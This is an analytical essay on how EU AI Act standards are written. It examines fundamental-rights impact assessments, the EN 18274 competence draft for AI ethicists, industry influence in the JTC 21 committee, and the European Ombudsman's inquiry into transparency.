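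Suppose 50 public hospitals use the same CV-sorting software and all name review by a recruiter as their main safeguard. This is plausible, since Rautio said the agency's research had found a strong reliance on human review. If the hospitals reported on a common template, a regulator could quickly see that one tool was screening applicants for 50 employers and that they all relied mainly on the same safeguard. It could then ask each hospital how many rejections its recruiters had reversed. Finding the same patterns in 50 reports with different formats would take much longer. Hospitals using a shared method could still reach different conclusions. ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, describes HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing AI's effects on human rights, as both replicable and based on context.

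This advantage depends on someone reading the answers and having the means to act on them. Rautio noted that many of the bodies that will oversee fundamental rights under the Act must do so without extra money or staff. The ITU found that monitoring and follow-up in this field were limited and largely voluntary.

The value of an impact assessment also depends on who can see its answers. Public bodies must generally enter a summary of their assessment in an EU database, with exceptions for areas such as policing and migration. An applicant rejected by the hospital could read the summary and challenge its account of the safeguards. Article 27 does not require a private bank to publish its assessment, so a customer refused a loan may have no published account to challenge.

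## Who should write the standards, and how does Panai's position meet its critics?

Rautio warns that few organisations have the expertise to assess fundamental rights. Panai thinks a recognised profession of AI ethicists should supply that expertise. Critics of AI standardisation worry more about who sits on the committees that write the rules, and some think private committees should not write them at all.

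### Panai's case for a profession

In an early, undated funding statement for StandICT.eu, Panai wrote that AI was creating a need for ethicists but that the profession lacked "standardised competencies". He argued that this made organisations hesitate to take up AI ethics. The CV-sorting company, for example, can check whether an accountant is qualified but has no agreed way to check whether an ethicist is competent.

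Panai's later statements on StandICT.eu emphasise small firms. He expects standards to help them hire competent ethicists, choose tools and train developers. He describes EN 18274, the standard on ethicists' competence, as a "professional benchmark" for a newly recognised occupation. He thinks it will support portable qualifications and so benefit both ethicists and their employers.

Members of the Association of AI Ethicists, which Panai heads, could gain from a recognised credential. The argument may still be right, but this interest is a reason to ask for evidence. The statements include no evidence that companies hold back because the credential is missing. Cost or lack of interest would also explain their hesitation.

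The statements make this case for companies, not standards committees, though it extends to them fairly easily. An ethicist in WG4, for example, might notice that the group's choice of which events to log affects how closely employers can watch their recruiters. But noticing this doesn't give the ethicist a mandate to make the choice. Unlike a union representative, who answers to workers, the ethicist may not answer to anyone the system affects.

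### What EN 18274 asks of an ethicist

CEN's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025), the draft that went to public enquiry, sets out eleven competences. Five concern governance, including training staff, dealing with outside groups and distinguishing ethical questions from legal ones. The other six apply to the life of an AI system and include impact assessment, auditing, ethical reasoning and mediation. Ethicists show their knowledge through qualifications and experience, and their skills through their ability to carry out the tasks.

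The competence on outside groups requires an ethicist to know how to identify the people with a stake in a system, to know the associations that represent consumers, workers and children, and to be able to negotiate between conflicting interests. The draft sets no levels of proficiency, so an examiner would have no scale for telling a beginner from an expert, although the drafters intended the document as a basis for a certification scheme.

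The draft describes ethicists as "advisors rather than judges". The organisation's leaders and relevant stakeholders make the final decisions, and moral deliberation must come from an internal committee, never from ethicists alone. This is close to Panai's view in the 2025 podcast that a board of competent people should make the choice.

The draft passed its enquiry with comments, according to ETUC, and WG4 planned to settle the remaining disputes in February 2026. The adopted standard has applied in Estonia since 17 August, according to the Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, EVS's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2026), which does not link it to any EU directive or regulation. A German edition followed in October. It costs at least €112.80, according to DIN's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2026), compared with €24.80 for the Estonian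 edition.

EN 18274 therefore gives no presumption of conformity, and the AI Act does not oblige the CV-sorting company to employ an ethicist. The European Commission also looks unlikely to cite the standard in the Official Journal. In a February 2026 reply to the EU Ombudsman, it listed criteria for reviewing standards, including that requirements should concern the product and not a company's competence or resources. The Commission has since cited EN 18286, which covers how a company organises its work, so the criterion is not absolute. But the Act requires companies to have a quality management system, and it does not require them to hire an ethicist.

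### Approval without power

Suppose the CV-sorting company hires a certified ethicist, who advises against launching until someone has explained why group B's selection rate is only 0.73 times group A's. The managers launch anyway and mention their certified ethicist in the sales brochure. The draft would not stop them, because it leaves organisations "complete discretion" over the ethicist's responsibilities. It also binds the ethicist to strict confidentiality, so customers would not learn of the advice.

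The draft offers two protections. It requires the ethicist's contract to ensure the independence needed for the job, but only recommends that the ethicist put safeguards for whistle-blowers in place. The description of the role doesn't say what happens to an ethicist whose advice is unwelcome.

EU data protection law is more specific about a similar role. A data protection officer also only advises, but reports directly to top management, and the company may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job. With similar protections, an ethicist could have some power without a veto. It would also help if the company had to record the ethicist's advice, and its reasons for rejecting any of it, where a regulator could read them. Tartaro's compliance case would be a natural place for that record.

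### Civil society in Panai's statements

Panai's fellowship statement mentions civil society organisations only as users of the finished trustworthiness framework, not as participants in writing it. This may be because the statement was a funding text about the impact of the work. However, his planned session with ANEC in October 2024 was to cover how to influence the draft.

The critics' evidence is about JTC 21 as a whole, not Panai's group in particular. Panai and the critics also made their statements in separate publications, so this comparison does not report a debate between them.

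### Who sits in JTC 21?

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the experts, and their code of conduct forbids participants from revealing one another's identity or employer without consent. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks corporate lobbying, tried to list the experts itself in *Bias baked in* and identified 143 people. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, but most of those firms had one person each, while Microsoft and IBM had four each.

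The researchers mainly searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21 on their profiles or whom others named in posts. They could not confirm every membership, and the Commission told them that more than 200 experts were involved. If the total was 200, the true share of companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 39% to 68%, depending on where the 57 missing people work. The researchers saw no reason to think that some groups advertise their membership more than others, but consultants, unlike civil servants, can win clients by mentioning JTC 21.

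The European Commission has changed its account of the experts' backgrounds. It told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority, and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it wrote that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

The newer claim comes from a survey that JTC 21 carried out in spring 2025. According to ETUC, 146 of 195 eligible people responded, and the sample may not be representative. Three-quarters is a good response rate, but answers from the other 49 could still overturn a narrow majority.

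The two counts may differ less than they appear to. Corporate Europe Observatory counted consultants with companies, whereas the survey's "independents" may include some consultants. A researcher could reasonably count Panai, a consultant who also teaches, with either the companies or the independents.

### How numbers become influence

Headcounts are a poor measure of who does the work. An official in one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow its work and at most five write the standards. In other interviews, JTC 21 experts from large companies tended to work in teams, which their employers could afford, while academics and civil society experts were often frustrated. One expert from a non-profit waited nine months for access to documents.

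A multinational can also join the national standards body of each country where it has a branch, and those bodies vote on the drafts. One expert recalled hearing people from seven countries give much the same opinion in a meeting, then realising that they all had the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. They must present the position their national committee has agreed, but another expert pointed out that a delegate can abstain in a way that leads everyone else to object.

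Many of these accounts are anonymous, and the group interviewed only a little over ten people. The accounts are good evidence that such tactics occur, but they don't reliably show how often the tactics succeed.

Large companies lost one of the best-documented disputes. According to an expert who took part, American technology firms pressed JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on AI management, as the quality management standard for the AI Act. But in ISO/IEC 42001, risk means risk to the organisation, so the CV-sorting company could weigh the harm to wrongly rejected applicants against its own lost sales. The Commission judged the standard unsuitable, and JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead.

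The dispute still delayed the start of that work by more than a year, and some interviewees suspected that large firms wanted the delay. Whatever the motive, the late standards helped to postpone the Act's duties, which benefited firms that had not prepared for it.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025, relying on two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in access to them. The group argued that the same openness should apply while experts are writing the standards. The European Commission disagreed on most points.

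| Demand | Commission's answer |
|---|---|
| Publish the experts' affiliations | It holds no such list and can see only which national body appointed each expert |
| Make consultants name their clients | Conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would not suit standards work |
| Publish minutes and working documents | Drafts have no legal effect before citation, and disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially |
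| Balance the membership better | Inclusiveness is already a priority, with funding and reporting duties |

The second answer is the weakest. Members of the Commission's expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and the Commission is right that this rule would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. But that is an objection to banning conflicts of interest, not to disclosing them, since a consultant could name the client and keep the seat.

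Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, was not satisfied at first. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she told the Commission's president that important questions remained about public access to minutes and the list of participants.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. She also encouraged it to press those bodies for more transparent procedures. Her office has no authority over CEN or CENELEC, so the decision clears the Commission but does not establish that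 the committee is balanced.

### Would wider membership cure the problem?

JTC 21 has been trying to widen participation since January 2023, when it created the Task Group Inclusiveness at the request of ETUC and Small Business Standards, which represents small firms. An ETUC representative has chaired the group from the start, and Cezara Popovici of ANEC became co-chair in 2025, according to ETUC. The group has proposed measures based on the survey, and in March 2025 JTC 21 issued advice on good practice in its working groups.

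EU grants pay for part of this participation. According to the European Commission, ANEC receives €1.37 million in an average year and ETUC €366,000, but that money has to cover all their standards work, not only AI.

These efforts have brought outsiders into the working groups. Small Business Standards convenes the group responsible for EN 18286, and ANEC has experts in every group. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC's experts with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning. It is hard to tell what they changed, because the drafts and minutes are confidential. Publishing the minutes would help show whether wider membership is working.

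Adding seats would not remove two obstacles. The organisations that the EU funds to represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment can discuss the drafts but cannot vote on them. They also have no automatic right to attend ISO and IEC meetings, where some of the text originates. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing were very similar to international ones.

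Panai's ethicists would not remove these obstacles either. Under the draft of EN 18274, a company's ethicist has to know which associations represent the people affected, but the company can decide whether to consult those associations. Representatives and ethicists could still help each other. Someone from a carers' organisation is more likely than an ethicist to notice that software marks people down for career gaps, and an ethicist could help turn that observation into a requirement for a committee to discuss.

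### Should private bodies decide such questions at all?

Some critics think standards committees should not decide questions of fundamental rights, however balanced their membership. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards are a sensible place for technical details, but that lawmakers cannot hand decisions about fundamental rights to private organisations. ETUC also leads the work on inclusiveness. It can consistently try to improve the process while Giorgi disputes its remit, because the standards will have legal effects whether or not unions attend. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant in standards work, thinks the decisive mistake came earlier, when industry persuaded legislators to treat a social problem as a technical one.

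The European Commission defends the system by arguing that public authorities have the final say. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, it reviews each standard before citing it, and national governments and the European Parliament can object afterwards. These checks can catch a standard that falls short of the law, as ISO/IEC 42001 did, but they help less when the law itself leaves the answer open. The Commission expects standards to leave no room for arbitrary choices and also to avoid interpreting legal requirements, and a committee can hardly do both when the law uses a word such as "acceptable".

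The Commission would write common specifications itself, so Parliament could question the people responsible and anyone could read the text for free. The Commission would still need technical advice, probably from many of the same companies, so it would have to disclose who had advised it. In February 2026 it had no plans to write common specifications for the AI Act, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

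Panai's recorded views do not fully match either side's. He rejects any universal number for what is acceptable, so he would leave less for a standards committee to decide than the Commission's criteria imply. But he would give the decision to a board inside the company. That board is also private, and it has a more direct financial interest in the answer than a committee that includes the company's competitors and consumer groups. Anyone who objects to JTC 21 settling such questions has even more reason to object to a company settling them alone, unless a public authority can examine the board's reasons and overrule it.
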